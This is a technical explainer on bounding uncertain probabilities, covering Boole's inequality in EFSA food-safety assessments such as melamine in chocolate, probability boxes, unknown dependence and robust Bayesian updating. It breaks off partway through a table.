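Suppose the engineers judge that a severe flood has a probability between 0.02 and 0.1, and that such a flood would jam the gate with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability of a flood with a jammed gate is the product of the two, so it lies between 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because the second probability is already conditional on the flood.

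The rule extends to longer chains if each judgement takes all the earlier events as given. The difference can be large. Suppose someone gives an interval of 0.6 to 0.8 for each of five events.

| What each interval describes | Lowest probability of all five | Highest probability of all five |
|---|---|---|
| The event by itself, with dependence unknown | 0 | 0.8 |
| The event, given that all the earlier ones have happened | 0.078 | 0.328 |

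Multi-step arguments about AI catastrophe usually need the second kind of judgement. Someone who multiplies ceilings of the first kind is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the steps are independent, and the result may be far too low.

If any step in a chain has a floor of zero, the floor for the whole chain is zero. The chain's ceiling is less sensitive to one weak step, because each step's ceiling also limits the whole chain. But the product covers only one route to the final event. A gate can also jam in dry weather, so the probability of a jam can exceed 0.03 even when 0.03 is a ceiling on the probability of a flood and a jam together.

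### The sum rule for calculations

*Probability bounds analysis* applies these inequalities to calculations with uncertain quantities. In an example from EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, a person's intake of a chemical is its concentration in a food multiplied by the amount eaten. The assessors judge that the concentration has less than a 10% probability of exceeding 10 mg/kg, and that the amount eaten has less than a 5% probability of exceeding 0.2 kg a day.

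If neither quantity exceeds its specified value, intake can't exceed 10 × 0.2, or 2 mg a day. So intake can exceed 2 mg a day only if at least one quantity exceeds its value. By Boole's inequality, the probability of that is less than 10% + 5%, or 15%.

The argument works for any output that rises whenever one of its inputs rises. Assessors choose a value for each input, set an upper bound on the probability that the input exceeds it, and calculate the output from the chosen values. The probability that the true output exceeds the calculated one is at most the sum of those bounds. If increasing an input lowers the output, as body weight lowers a dose per kilogram, assessors use the input's reciprocal instead.

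A more general version covers calculations that don't move in one direction. Each input gets a range and a minimum probability, p₁ to pₙ, that the range contains the true value. The assessors then find every output that the ranges allow. The true output lies among these with a probability of at least

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

No upper bound below 15% follows from the two judgements about food alone. The concentration might be barely above 10 mg/kg in almost 10% of the possibilities, and consumption barely above 0.2 kg in a separate 5%, with each exactly at its specified value otherwise. Intake would then exceed 2 mg with a probability of almost 15%.

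With twenty inputs, ceilings of 5% each add up to 100%, which is uninformative. To keep the total at 10%, the assessors would need ceilings averaging 0.5%, so they would have to choose more extreme values for the inputs, which would produce a more extreme output. Each set of chosen values also gives a bound at only one level of the output. Repeating the calculation at many levels leads towards a probability box, which bounds a whole distribution.

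### Melamine in chocolate

In 2008 EFSA assessed the risk from melamine, an industrial chemical that had contaminated milk products from China. Benford and colleagues reused the case to compare methods. They wanted the worst-case daily dose for a one-year-old who eats chocolate made with contaminated milk powder. The dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, is

concentration in the milk powder × milk powder's share of the chocolate × chocolate eaten ÷ body weight.

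| Input | Specified value | Probability of a worse value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration | 3,750 mg/kg | at most 3.5% |
| Highest share of milk powder | 0.295 | at most 2% |
| Highest daily consumption | 0.095 kg | at most 2.5% |
| Lowest body weight | 5.6 kg | at most 2% |

The specified values give a dose of 3,750 × 0.295 × 0.095 ÷ 5.6, or 18.8 mg/kg. The ceilings add up to 10%, so the worst-case dose has at most a 10% probability of exceeding 18.8 mg/kg.

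In a real assessment, experts would probably supply these ceilings directly. Here Benford and colleagues took them from full probability distributions that they had also used in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random input values and records the results. We can therefore see how loose the bound is by comparing it with the simulation, which gave a median dose of 10.6 mg/kg and a 2.5% probability of exceeding 14.8 mg/kg.

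The probability of exceeding 18.8 must be lower still. The same opinion includes a quick approximation that treats the inputs as independent and the logarithm of the dose as following a bell curve with a mean of 1.031 and a standard deviation of 0.070. These figures imply about a 1 in 4,000 chance of a dose above 18.8. That is probably too high, because the approximation exaggerates the most extreme doses.

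It would be natural to blame the gap between 10% and 1 in 4,000 on the refusal to assume independence. But adding independence to the four ceilings barely changes the result:

1 − (0.965 × 0.98 × 0.975 × 0.98) ≈ 9.6%.

Most of the slack arises because one input can exceed its specified value without the dose exceeding 18.8 mg/kg. Suppose a child eats 0.096 kg of chocolate, just over the specified 0.095, while the other inputs are at their medians of 3,093 mg/kg, 0.278 and 6.0 kg. The dose is then only 13.8 mg/kg, but the sum rule still counts this case toward the 10%. Even 0.10 kg, the maximum consumption in the simulation, would give only 14.3 mg/kg with the other inputs at their medians.

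Dependence still matters to anyone who wants to rely on the much smaller figure of 1 in 4,000, which assumes independence. Suppose the four inputs always move together, all raising the dose or all lowering it, and each exceeds its value exactly as often as its ceiling allows. All four would then exceed their values together with a probability of 2%, and at least one would do so with a probability of 3.5%. The probability of a dose above 18.8 would lie between those figures, well below 10% but at least eighty times the figure for independence. The sum rule gives a loose bound, but that bound holds even if the inputs are linked in a way the assessors had not considered.

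Benford and colleagues accept that the ceiling may be much higher than a more refined calculation would give. They recommend the method mainly as a first step. If the loose bound is enough for the decision, the assessors can stop there. Otherwise, they need more detailed judgements.

### When doses vary between children

The worst-case calculation has a single true answer that the assessors don't know. Actual doses also vary from child to child and from day to day. A second version of the melamine example therefore concerns the 95th percentile of the dose, the level that the dose exceeds on only 5% of the days when a child eats the chocolate. This version applies the sum rule twice, first for variation and then for lack of knowledge.

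The first step uses the concentration that 2% of cases exceed and, for each of the other three inputs, the value that only 1% of cases go beyond in the harmful direction. Multiplying and dividing these values as before gives a dose D. The actual dose can be higher than D only if at least one input is beyond its chosen value, which happens in at most 5% of cases (2% + 1% + 1% + 1%). The 95th percentile of the dose therefore cannot be higher than D.

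The published opinion reverses this inequality, both in the formula and in the argument that follows, so that the 95th percentile is *at least* D. The direction matters because the second step puts an upper bound on D, which would not limit a percentile that could be larger than D. With the inequality corrected, the argument is valid and the opinion's numerical conclusion stands.

In the second step, the assessors account for their uncertainty about the four percentiles that make up D. They specify 4,400 mg/kg, 0.295, 0.075 kg and 7 kg, and for each value they judge that there is at most a 2.5% probability that the true percentile is worse. These values give a dose of 13.9 mg/kg. The 95th percentile of the dose therefore has at most a 10% probability of exceeding 13.9 mg/kg.

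That result is much weaker than it looks. EFSA's tolerable daily intake for melamine was 0.5 mg/kg, so what matters is whether the 95th percentile of the dose is above or below 0.5. A simulation that kept variation and lack of knowledge separate put the 97.5th percentile at about 0.53, with an upper limit of 1.04. It estimated that the dose exceeds the tolerable intake on 2.7% of days, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 5.5%, so the 95th percentile is probably below 0.5. The upper bound of 13.9 is correct but too high to settle this, because it multiplies four near-extreme values that rarely occur together.

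### A bound with room to spare

The method did better in *Risks for animal and human health*, EFSA's 2024 opinion on polychlorinated naphthalenes. The assessors calculated the *margin of exposure*, which is the dose that begins to cause harm in rats divided by people's exposure. A larger margin is safer.

Three exposure experts each gave a figure that they were 95% sure was high enough to cover the most exposed group, including breast-fed infants. Their figures were 500, 800 and 900 picograms per kilogram of body weight per day. Three toxicologists each chose an extra safety factor to make up for gaps in the animal studies. They chose 2.5, 5 and 10, and each was at least 90% sure that their own factor was large enough to be protective.

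The harmful dose was 0.05 mg/kg, or 50 million pg/kg. Dividing it by the highest exposure, 900 pg/kg, gives a margin of about 55,600. The standard safety factors of 10, 10 and 2, multiplied by the most cautious extra factor of 10, require a margin of at least 2,000, so the calculated margin was about 28 times the minimum. For the least cautious pair of experts, it was 200 times the minimum, and the other combinations fell in between.

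By the sum rule, the probability that the exposure figure or the safety factor is inadequate is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. So for each pair of experts, there is at least an 85% probability that the true ratio is at least as high as the calculated one. The lowest calculated ratio was 28, and a ratio of 1 would be enough to rule out a health concern, so the assessors decided they didn't need a more refined method.

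The opinion's final conclusion went well beyond 85%, to at least 99% certainty that these chemicals, at current levels in food, raise no health concern. The sum rule could not give that figure. It limits the probability that exposure is above 900 picograms but not how far above it could be, so it can't separate a shortfall of a few per cent from one large enough to use up a factor of 28. Six experts reached the 99% figure by judgement. Their individual probabilities ranged from "at least 85%" to "more than 99%", and one of them thought "more than 95%" would be a better consensus. They also had to allow for things the calculation left out, such as the difference between the mixture the rats ate and the mixture in human food. The conclusion doesn't cover damage to genes, because the assessors had too little evidence to put any probability on it.

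The experts could have obtained more of the 99% from the calculation itself. If they had given an exposure limit and a safety factor, and been 99.5% sure of each, the sum rule would have put the probability that either was inadequate at no more than 1%. The original figures passed the test by a factor of 28, so these more cautious ones might well have passed too.

### When the margin is close to the threshold

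Another EFSA opinion shows why such room matters. In *Update of the risk assessment of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) in food*, Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues (2024) assessed ten flame retardants that accumulate in the body. They judged that a combined margin of exposure below 25 would raise a health concern. About half the food measurements were too low for the laboratories to detect or quantify, so they made a low and a high estimate of exposure. When they included all four chemicals with adequate or partial toxicity data, average exposure in every age group gave a margin above 25 on the low estimate and below 25 on the high one.

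To support a finding of concern, the sum rule needs lower bounds on exposure and toxicity. Cautious upper bounds on exposure would have pushed the margin below 25 without showing that exposure really is that high. Assessors might instead put at most a 15% probability on exposure being lower than some figure, and at most 15% on the chemicals being less toxic than some level. If those two values together gave a margin below 25, there would be at least a 70% probability of a concern.

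The result also depended heavily on one chemical, BDE-153, for which the assessors had found only a single toxicity study. Without it, the margins were far above 25. Schrenk and colleagues used expert elicitation to account for this and the other uncertainties, and reported their certainty as lower bounds. In half of the dietary surveys, they were more than 70% certain that toddlers' average exposure raised a concern about reproduction or development, and more than 50% certain that it raised a concern about behaviour. In some surveys, they were more than 90% certain of a concern about reproduction or development for the most exposed toddlers. Overall, they concluded that a health concern was "likely", which EFSA's guidance defines as a probability of 66% to 90%.

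## Probability boxes: bounding a whole distribution

The sum rule put a 10% ceiling on the probability that a child's dose of melamine exceeds 18.8 mg/kg. A *probability box*, or p-box, gives bounds on the probability of exceeding each possible dose.

### Reading a p-box

A *cumulative distribution function* gives, for each value x, the probability that a quantity is x or less. On a graph it climbs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. A p-box consists of two such curves, a left edge and a right edge, and the true curve lies somewhere between them.

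Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, draw an example probability box for a quantity X. A vertical line at 10 meets the right edge at 0 and the left edge at 25%, so the probability that X is below 10 is between 0 and 25%. A horizontal line at 95% meets the edges at 18.5 and 26, so the 95th percentile of X is between 18.5 and 26. Subtracting the probability of being below a level from 1 gives the probability of exceeding it, so X has at least a 75% probability of being above 10. The right edge gives the upper bounds on exceeding a level, which usually matter most for a risk.

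The gap between the edges shows lack of knowledge, and their slope shows variation. If the edges coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution. If one edge jumps from 0 to 1 at a and the other does so at b, the p-box shows only that the quantity lies between a and b.

### Building a p-box from limited information

Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 10 and has a mean of 1. If it were 5 or more with a probability above 0.2, those cases alone would contribute more than 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the mean, and no other case could bring the mean back down, because the quantity is never negative. The same reasoning at any level x above 1 gives

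P(X ≥ x) ≤ 1/x.

This is *Markov's inequality*, and it supplies the right edge. The left edge depends on the maximum. If the quantity were 0 with a probability above 0.9, the remaining cases could not bring the mean up to 1 even if all of them were at 10. For a minimum m, a maximum M and a mean μ, the general bounds are

- P(X ≥ x) ≤ (μ − m)/(x − m) for x above the mean
- P(X ≤ x) ≤ (M − μ)/(M − x) for x below the mean.

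Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) warn in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* that the range must cover every possible value, including values more extreme than any in the data. People tend to set ranges too narrow. Ferson and colleagues cite studies in which the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges between 20% and 45% of the time.

An analyst who also knows the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, can use a one-sided form of *Chebyshev's inequality*. The probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), and the same limit applies below the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, a value of 10 is nine standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of a value at least that high is at most 1/82, or about 1.2%. With only the range and mean, the upper bound is 10%. A normal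 distribution (the bell curve) with the same mean and standard deviation would give a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁹, but knowing the mean and standard deviation doesn't establish that the distribution is normal.

Assuming a particular family of distributions is sometimes justified. For example, the sum of many small, independent errors is approximately normal. Suppose a normal quantity has a mean between 5.6 and 6 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5. At each value, the edges of its p-box are the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities among the allowed normal distributions. The probability of a value of 4 or less ranges from 2%, with the higher mean and smaller standard deviation, to 14%, with the lower mean and larger standard deviation. The 95th percentile is between 7.2 and 8.5.

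Experts often find it easier to name a few *quantiles*, the values that a quantity stays below with given probabilities. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) builds a p-box for the probability that an imported animal has an infection, using a minimum of 0.0002, a median of 0.0016 and a maximum of 0.0032. The box has stepped edges because the cumulative probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5 between the minimum and the median, and anything from 0.5 to 1 between the median and the maximum. Each further quantile adds a step and narrows the box.

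Measurements can supply the edges too. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues use these fifteen:

3, 8, 11, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21, 25, 28, 32, 38.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov band* is the fraction of the sample at or below each level, plus or minus a fixed margin. For fifteen values and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.338. Ten of the fifteen values are 20 or less, so the probability of a value of 20 or less is between 0.33 and 1. The median is between 11 and 28. The method works for any shape of distribution but requires independent draws from the same distribution.

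At 38, the largest measurement, the right edge is only at 0.66. The data therefore allow a probability of up to 34% for values above 38 and don't limit how large those values might be. The analyst has to supply a maximum, and each unit added to it raises the upper bound on the mean by about a third of a unit.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov band also gives a weaker guarantee than a p-box built from a true range and mean, because it encloses the whole true distribution in only 95% of repeated samples. If a calculation uses two such bands, Boole's inequality implies that both enclose their distributions at least 90% of the time, so we can claim no more than 90% confidence in the result.

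### Calculating with slices

Once the inputs have p-boxes, they can be combined. Suppose a plant needs two repairs, one after the other. Each takes between 0 and 6 hours, with a median of 2 hours. The p-box for one repair splits into two horizontal slices, each with probability one half. The time is between 0 and 2 hours in the first slice and between 2 and 6 hours in the second. For each pair of slices, one from each repair, adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives the range of possible total times.

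| | Second repair: 0–2 hours | Second repair: 2–6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **First repair: 0–2 hours** | 0–4 | 2–8 |
| **First repair: 2–6 hours** | 2–8 | 4–12 |

If the repair times are independent, each pair has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Only the 4–12 pair allows a total above 8 hours, so the upper probability of exceeding 8 hours is 1/4. No pair guarantees such a total, so the lower probability is 0.

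The same steps work for smooth edges, with thinner slices. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues cut each p-box into 100 slices of 1%. The interval for a slice runs from the left edge at the bottom of the slice to the right edge at the top, so any error from the slicing can only widen the result. In one of their examples, the lowest slice of one quantity is 11.0 to 15.0, and the lowest slice of another is 10 to 11.4. The pair's total is between 21 and 26.4, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Adding up the probabilities of all 10,000 such pairs in order of their lower ends gives the left edge of the answer, and adding them in order of their upper ends gives the right edge. The analyst can then merge the 10,000 intervals back into 100, again rounding outwards, before the next step of the calculation.

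For other operations, the analyst multiplies, divides or subtracts the intervals instead of adding them. Dempster–Shafer theory is also built on lists of intervals with probabilities attached, so the two methods share much of their arithmetic.

### When dependence is unknown

A missing spare part might delay both repairs. If nobody knows whether this is likely, the four pairs in the table need not have a probability of 1/4 each. Each row and column must still add up to 1/2, so the 4–12 pair can have any probability from 0 to 1/2. The upper probability of exceeding 8 hours therefore rises to 1/2, which would be the true probability if both repairs took 2 hours or both took 6, with equal probability.

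With more slices, finding the largest and smallest probabilities becomes a linear programme, like the one that gave the expected loss from the factory leak. The unknowns are the probabilities of the pairs, and the conditions are the row and column totals. For sums there is also a shortcut. If X + Y is at least z, then either X is at least x or Y is at least z − x, whatever value of x we pick. So by Boole's inequality,

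P(X + Y ≥ z) ≤ P(X ≥ x) + P(Y ≥ z − x).

With p-boxes, we can try every way of splitting z and keep the smallest answer. Andrey Kolmogorov asked how much the distribution of a sum can vary when we know only the distributions of its parts, and Makarov published the solution in 1981.

The answer is *best possible* for a single operation on two p-boxes, which means that at each level, some pair of distributions inside the boxes, combined in some way, reaches the bound or comes as close to it as we like. Some curves between the edges of the answer may still be impossible, and one curve may not be able to reach an edge at several levels at once.

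### Quantities that appear twice

Bounds can become too wide when the same uncertain quantity appears more than once in a calculation. Suppose two pipes leak at rates X and Y, each between 1 and 2 litres an hour, and we want the first pipe's share of the total, X/(X + Y). Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a share between 1/4 and 1, but a share of 1 would require the first pipe to leak 2 litres an hour in the numerator and 1 litre an hour in the denominator. Rewriting the share as 1/(1 + Y/X) removes the repetition and gives the correct bounds, 1/3 and 2/3.

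Repeating a variable is worse in a calculation that assumes independence, because the answer may be wrong as well as too wide. If a quantity X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the difference X − X is always zero, but a program that treats the two copies as independent will report a probability of 1/8 that the difference exceeds 0.5. Allowing any dependence between the copies gives a range from 0 to 1/2 for that probability, which includes the true value of 0. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues recommend rearranging the formula to remove the repetition where possible, and otherwise treating the copies as perfectly correlated.

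### What the edges leave out

A p-box can also lose information in a single addition, even when no quantity appears more than once. Suppose two quantities each lie between 0 and 10 with a mean of 1, and nobody knows how they depend on each other. We want an upper bound on the probability that their sum is at least 10.

Each p-box gives P(X ≥ x) ≤ 1/x. Splitting 10 into 5 and 5 gives 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Other splits, such as 2 and 8 (0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625), give higher figures, so the p-boxes imply a probability of at most 0.4.

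We can get a tighter bound without p-boxes. The means add whatever the dependence, so the sum has a mean of 2, and Markov's inequality applied directly to the sum gives 2/10, or 0.2. This is the lowest possible upper bound, because both quantities might equal 5 together with probability 0.2 and equal 0 otherwise.

The extra 0.2 comes from distributions that break the original condition. If the sum had a 40% chance of reaching 10, its mean would be at least 4. The p-box allows this because each point on its right edge comes from a different distribution. A quantity with a mean of 1 can have a 20% chance of reaching 5 or a 10% chance of reaching 10, but not both. A distribution that followed the whole right edge would do both, and its mean would be about 3.3.

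Assuming independence doesn't fully make up for the loss, because the two p-boxes then give an upper bound of about 0.244, still higher than the 0.2 that follows from the means with no assumption about dependence. The analyst can remedy this by keeping the mean with the p-box, since Ferson and Siegrist's definition lets a p-box include limits on the mean and variance as well as its edges. The analyst can then calculate the mean of the sum separately, derive a second p-box from it and keep only the region where the two boxes overlap.

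A p-box can also omit gaps between possible values. Suppose a valve's opening is always below 0.1 or above 0.9, but nobody knows how often it is in each range. Its p-box is the same as that of a valve whose opening might be anything from 0 to 1.

### Interval analysis and Monte Carlo simulation

*Interval analysis* uses only the lowest and highest possible values. For the two quantities with means of 1, it puts the sum between 0 and 20, so the probability of reaching 10 could be anything from 0 to 1. Monte Carlo simulation gives a single probability, but the analyst must first choose a distribution for each quantity and a form of dependence between them.

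Two choices of distribution show how much can depend on this. In the first, each quantity is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. In the second, each has a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, scaled to cover 0 to 10, whose density falls smoothly from its peak at 0. Both choices fit the given range and mean, and the quantities are independent in each.

| Method | Probability that the sum is at least 10 |
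|---|---|
| Interval analysis | 0 to 1 |
| P-boxes, unknown dependence | 0 to 0.4 |
| P-boxes, independence | 0 to 0.244 |
| Ranges and means together, unknown dependence | 0 to 0.2 |
| Simulation, each quantity 0 or 10 | 0.19 |
| Simulation, smooth curve | 0.00002 |

The last two figures differ by a factor of more than 9,000. A simulation of 10,000 draws from the smooth curve would probably contain no sum of 10 or more, and an analyst who saw only that result might conclude that the risk was negligible.

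Ferson and Siegrist describe a poll on an email list for risk analysts, which asked what one can say about A + B if A is between 2 and 4 and B is between 3 and 5. Half the respondents gave the interval from 5 to 9. The other half assumed that all values of A and B in their ranges were equally likely, and simulated a triangular distribution with its peak at 7. This distribution puts more than two-thirds of the probability between 6.1 and 7.9, though nothing in the question favours the middle. Ferson and Siegrist consider the interval the right answer, and for that question they seem right. For the two quantities with known means, though, an interval discards useful evidence.

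Repeating a simulation with different correlations doesn't capture all the uncertainty about dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, point out that a correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line and generally reveals little else about how they are related. Suppose two quantities, X and Y, are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 25. If they are independent, the probability that their sum is below 10 is about 5.6%. If their dependence is unknown, the upper bound on that probability is one third. To approach it, values of X between 1 and 9 must pair with values of Y that bring the total to just under 10, while the higher values pair only with each other. Few simulations would include that pattern. Ferson and Siegrist found that even knowing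 the correlation is exactly zero leaves the p-box for the sum almost as wide as knowing nothing about the dependence.

### Failure probabilities and computing cost

Engineers use p-boxes to bound the probability that a structure fails. Suppose a bracket's safety margin is 9 + A + B kilonewtons, and the bracket breaks if the margin is zero or less. A is a fixed installation error between −1 and 1. B is the variation in the load, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2.

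In the worst case, A is −1 and the standard deviation is 2. The bracket then breaks if B is −8 or lower, which is four standard deviations below its mean and has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. In the best case, B would have to be ten standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. This lower bound is practically zero, so only the upper bound of 1 in 32,000 is useful.

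A formula gives these bounds directly, but a realistic structure may need a slow computer model. One approach uses two loops. The outer loop tries different values of A and the standard deviation, and the inner loop simulates the load for each pair. Even in the worst case, a million simulated loads would produce only about 32 failures, and each pair needs its own simulation. Another approach draws random slices from the p-box for B and finds the best and worst margins within each slice. It gives the same bounds here and doesn't require B to be normal.

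Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, find out which uncertainty matters most by "pinching", which means replacing an uncertain input with a more precise one and seeing how much the answer narrows. Fixing A at 0 lowers the upper bound on the failure probability to about 1 in 290,000. Fixing the standard deviation at 1 lowers it to less than one in a trillion, but fixing it at 2 leaves the bound unchanged. Studying the load therefore seems more promising than studying the installation, but pinching shows only what the engineers might gain from better data, because the actual gain depends on the value they find.

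Engineers often use subset simulation to estimate the probability of rare failures, approaching the failure through a series of less rare events. *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability* (2026) modifies one version to combine uncertain quantities without assuming a particular dependence between them, and the resulting estimate is a p-box.

Iskandar's study shows how dependence affects the results of a complete risk model and how much computation it takes to find that effect. In the model, inspectors test ten animals from an imported herd. They destroy the herd if they find an infection, but if they miss an infection, there may be an outbreak. The infection probability has the staircase p-box described above. The cost of an outbreak is between 5 million and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. Two ordinary distributions describe how often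 the test correctly identifies infected and healthy animals.

If all the inputs are independent, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0 and 0.477. Allowing any dependence between the infection probability and the outbreak cost raises the upper bound to 0.502. Allowing any dependence between those two inputs and the accuracy of the test gives the widest result, with an upper bound of 0.525. Dependence materially affects the bounds, as Iskandar concludes, but most of the width is already there under independence, so better evidence about infection rates and outbreak costs would probably help more than evidence about dependence.

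The figures also contain some numerical error. Allowing any dependence between the two measures of test accuracy should never narrow the bounds, because independence is one of the possibilities. Yet in one comparison it lowers the upper bound from 0.477 to 0.475. The differences are small, but the bounds are approximate rather than guaranteed.

For the widest case, Iskandar cut each of the four inputs into twenty slices, which gave 160,000 combinations. Each combination required the model's output at sixteen corner points, or about 2.6 million evaluations in total. Checking only the corners is safe if the highest and lowest losses always occur there. Each level of loss then needed two linear programmes with 160,000 unknown probabilities. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs: twenty inputs with only five slices each would produce about 95 trillion. Iskandar suggests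 evaluating a sample of the combinations or replacing a slow model with a faster approximation. Either shortcut introduces error, and the p-box stays a guaranteed bound only if the analyst can limit that error and widen the edges to include it.

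## Robust Bayesian analysis: updating many priors at once

Probability bounds analysis starts from bounds that the assessors already have, and those bounds should change when new evidence arrives. Someone with a point probability would use *Bayes' rule*, which turns a *prior*, the probability before the evidence, into a *posterior*, the probability after it. *Robust Bayesian analysis* extends this to people who can't defend a single prior. They choose a class of priors, apply Bayes' rule to each one, and report the lowest and highest posteriors. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), the statisticians Box and Huber seem to have introduced the approach independently. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Gong and Meng define the same procedure for credal sets and call it the *generalised Bayes rule*.

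Suppose engineers put the probability that a dam has a hidden crack between 0.01 and 0.20. A sensor then detects seepage, which is ten times as likely if there is a crack as if there isn't, giving a *likelihood ratio* of ten. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

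| | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01 | 1/99 | 10/99 | 0.09 |
| Highest | 0.20 | 1/4 | 10/4 | 0.71 |

A higher prior always leads to a higher posterior here, so the engineers need to check only the two ends of the interval.

The new interval is more than three times as wide as the old one, even though the engineers have learned something useful. The higher odds are still about 25 times the lower ones, but the same ratio of odds covers a wider range of probabilities in the middle of the scale than near 0. Enough evidence does eventually bring the probabilities together. Two more readings of the same strength, each independent of the others, would narrow the interval to between 0.91 and 0.996.

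If the likelihood ratio is also uncertain, the engineers can pair every prior with every ratio they consider possible. For ratios from 5 to 20, the posterior lies between 0.05 and 0.83.

### Ten per cent doubt about a prior

When the unknown is a quantity, the prior is a distribution over its possible values. Suppose a pump has an unknown failure rate x, and it starts in all 100 trials. If the trials are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰, which statisticians call the *likelihood* of x. An analyst might begin with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The posterior probability that the failure rate is above 5% is then 0.95¹⁰¹, about 0.6%.

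The analyst may not fully trust the uniform prior. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, describe a common way to build a class around a prior that someone has already chosen. The *ε-contamination class* contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) × (original prior) + ε × q,

where ε is a small number that expresses the amount of doubt and q, in the simplest version, can be any distribution at all.

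The analyst can find the extremes without trying every q. As *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) points out, mixtures in which q puts all its weight on a single value generate the whole class. To make a claim A as probable as possible, q should sit on the value inside A that has the highest likelihood. To make A as improbable as possible, q should sit on the value outside A that has the highest likelihood. Write p for the posterior probability of A under the original prior, m for the average likelihood under that prior, and L₁ and L₀ for the highest likelihoods inside and outside A. Then

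- highest posterior = [(1 − ε)mp + εL₁] / [(1 − ε)m + εL₁]
- lowest posterior = (1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + εL₀].

For the pump, let A be the claim that the failure rate is above 5%. The average likelihood m is 1/101. The highest likelihood inside A is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and the highest outside it is 1, for a pump that never fails. With ε = 0.1, the posterior probability of A lies between 0.05% and 6.8%.

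Ten per cent doubt about the prior can therefore raise the analyst's figure as much as twelvefold. The uniform prior puts most of its weight on high failure rates, which the trials have made very improbable. Little of that weight remains after updating, so a contaminating distribution placed at well-chosen failure rates can have a large effect on the result. After 200 trials without a failure, the upper figure would drop below 0.1%.

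Other classes contain every prior with specified quantiles or averages, or every prior within a fixed distance of a starting one. The class should include any prior a reasonable person might hold, but a very large class can make the answer useless. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* shows that the method can give stable answers when a few adjustable numbers describe the class. The answers can become extremely unstable when the class fixes only finitely many features of the prior and leaves infinitely many others open.

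### A hundred trials without a failure

Walley's *imprecise beta model* is a class for people who want to say as little as possible about the failure rate beforehand. It consists of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for an unknown rate. Two numbers describe each one: its mean, t, which is also the prior probability of failure on the next trial, and its strength, s. After n failures in N trials, the probability that the next trial fails is

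(n + st) / (N + s).

In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) explain this formula as a weighted average of the prior mean t and the observed proportion n/N, with weights s and N.

Walley's model fixes s and allows every t between 0 and 1. Before any trials, the probability of failure could be anything from 0 to 1. After n failures in N trials, it lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). These bounds are the failure rates you would get by adding s imaginary trials to the data, all successes for the lower bound and all failures for the upper.

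For the pump, n is 0 and N is 100. The lower probability of failure on the next trial is 0, and it will stay 0 until the pump fails. The upper probability is 2/102, or about 0.0196, if s = 2, and 1/101, or about 0.0099, if s = 1.

The analyst has to choose s, because it can't be estimated from the trials. A larger s makes the interval shrink more slowly. With s = 1, which *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) describes as a frequent choice in models of this kind, a single trial halves the width of the interval. With s = 2, that takes two trials. Walley recommended a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), which studies the version of the model for more than two outcomes. The interval for a larger s always contains the interval for a smaller one, so s = 2 is the more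 cautious choice. The upper probability of at least one failure in the *next* hundred trials is 50% with s = 1 and about 75% with s = 2.

These small values of s can cause trouble when the analyst does have prior information. Troffaes and colleagues studied failures that disable several backup components at once. In their example, an expert expects 1.5% of failures in a four-component system to disable exactly three components, but none of the 36 recorded failures did. Even if the analyst treats 1.5% as an upper bound on the prior mean, s = 2 cuts the upper probability to less than 0.1%, which Troffaes and colleagues consider far too fast. They suggest setting s to the number of single-component failures in a row that the expert would need to see before halving the upper probability of a multiple failure. They thought ten was reasonable here, which gives an upper probability of about 0.3%.

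They also recommend a range for s, because it widens the result when the data conflict with the prior. In another of their examples, two power lines supply a group of customers. In national statistics, between 10% and 20% of failures affect both lines. Locally, 3 of 11 failures (27%) affected both. With s fixed at 4, the posterior share is between 22.7% and 25.3%. If s can be anything from 1 to 4, the upper bound rises to 26.7%, which makes the interval about 50% wider.

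### Why the 95% limit is a different figure

The usual 95% upper confidence limit on the pump's failure rate is about 0.03, the value of x for which (1 − x)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05.

| Figure after 100 trials without a failure | Value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
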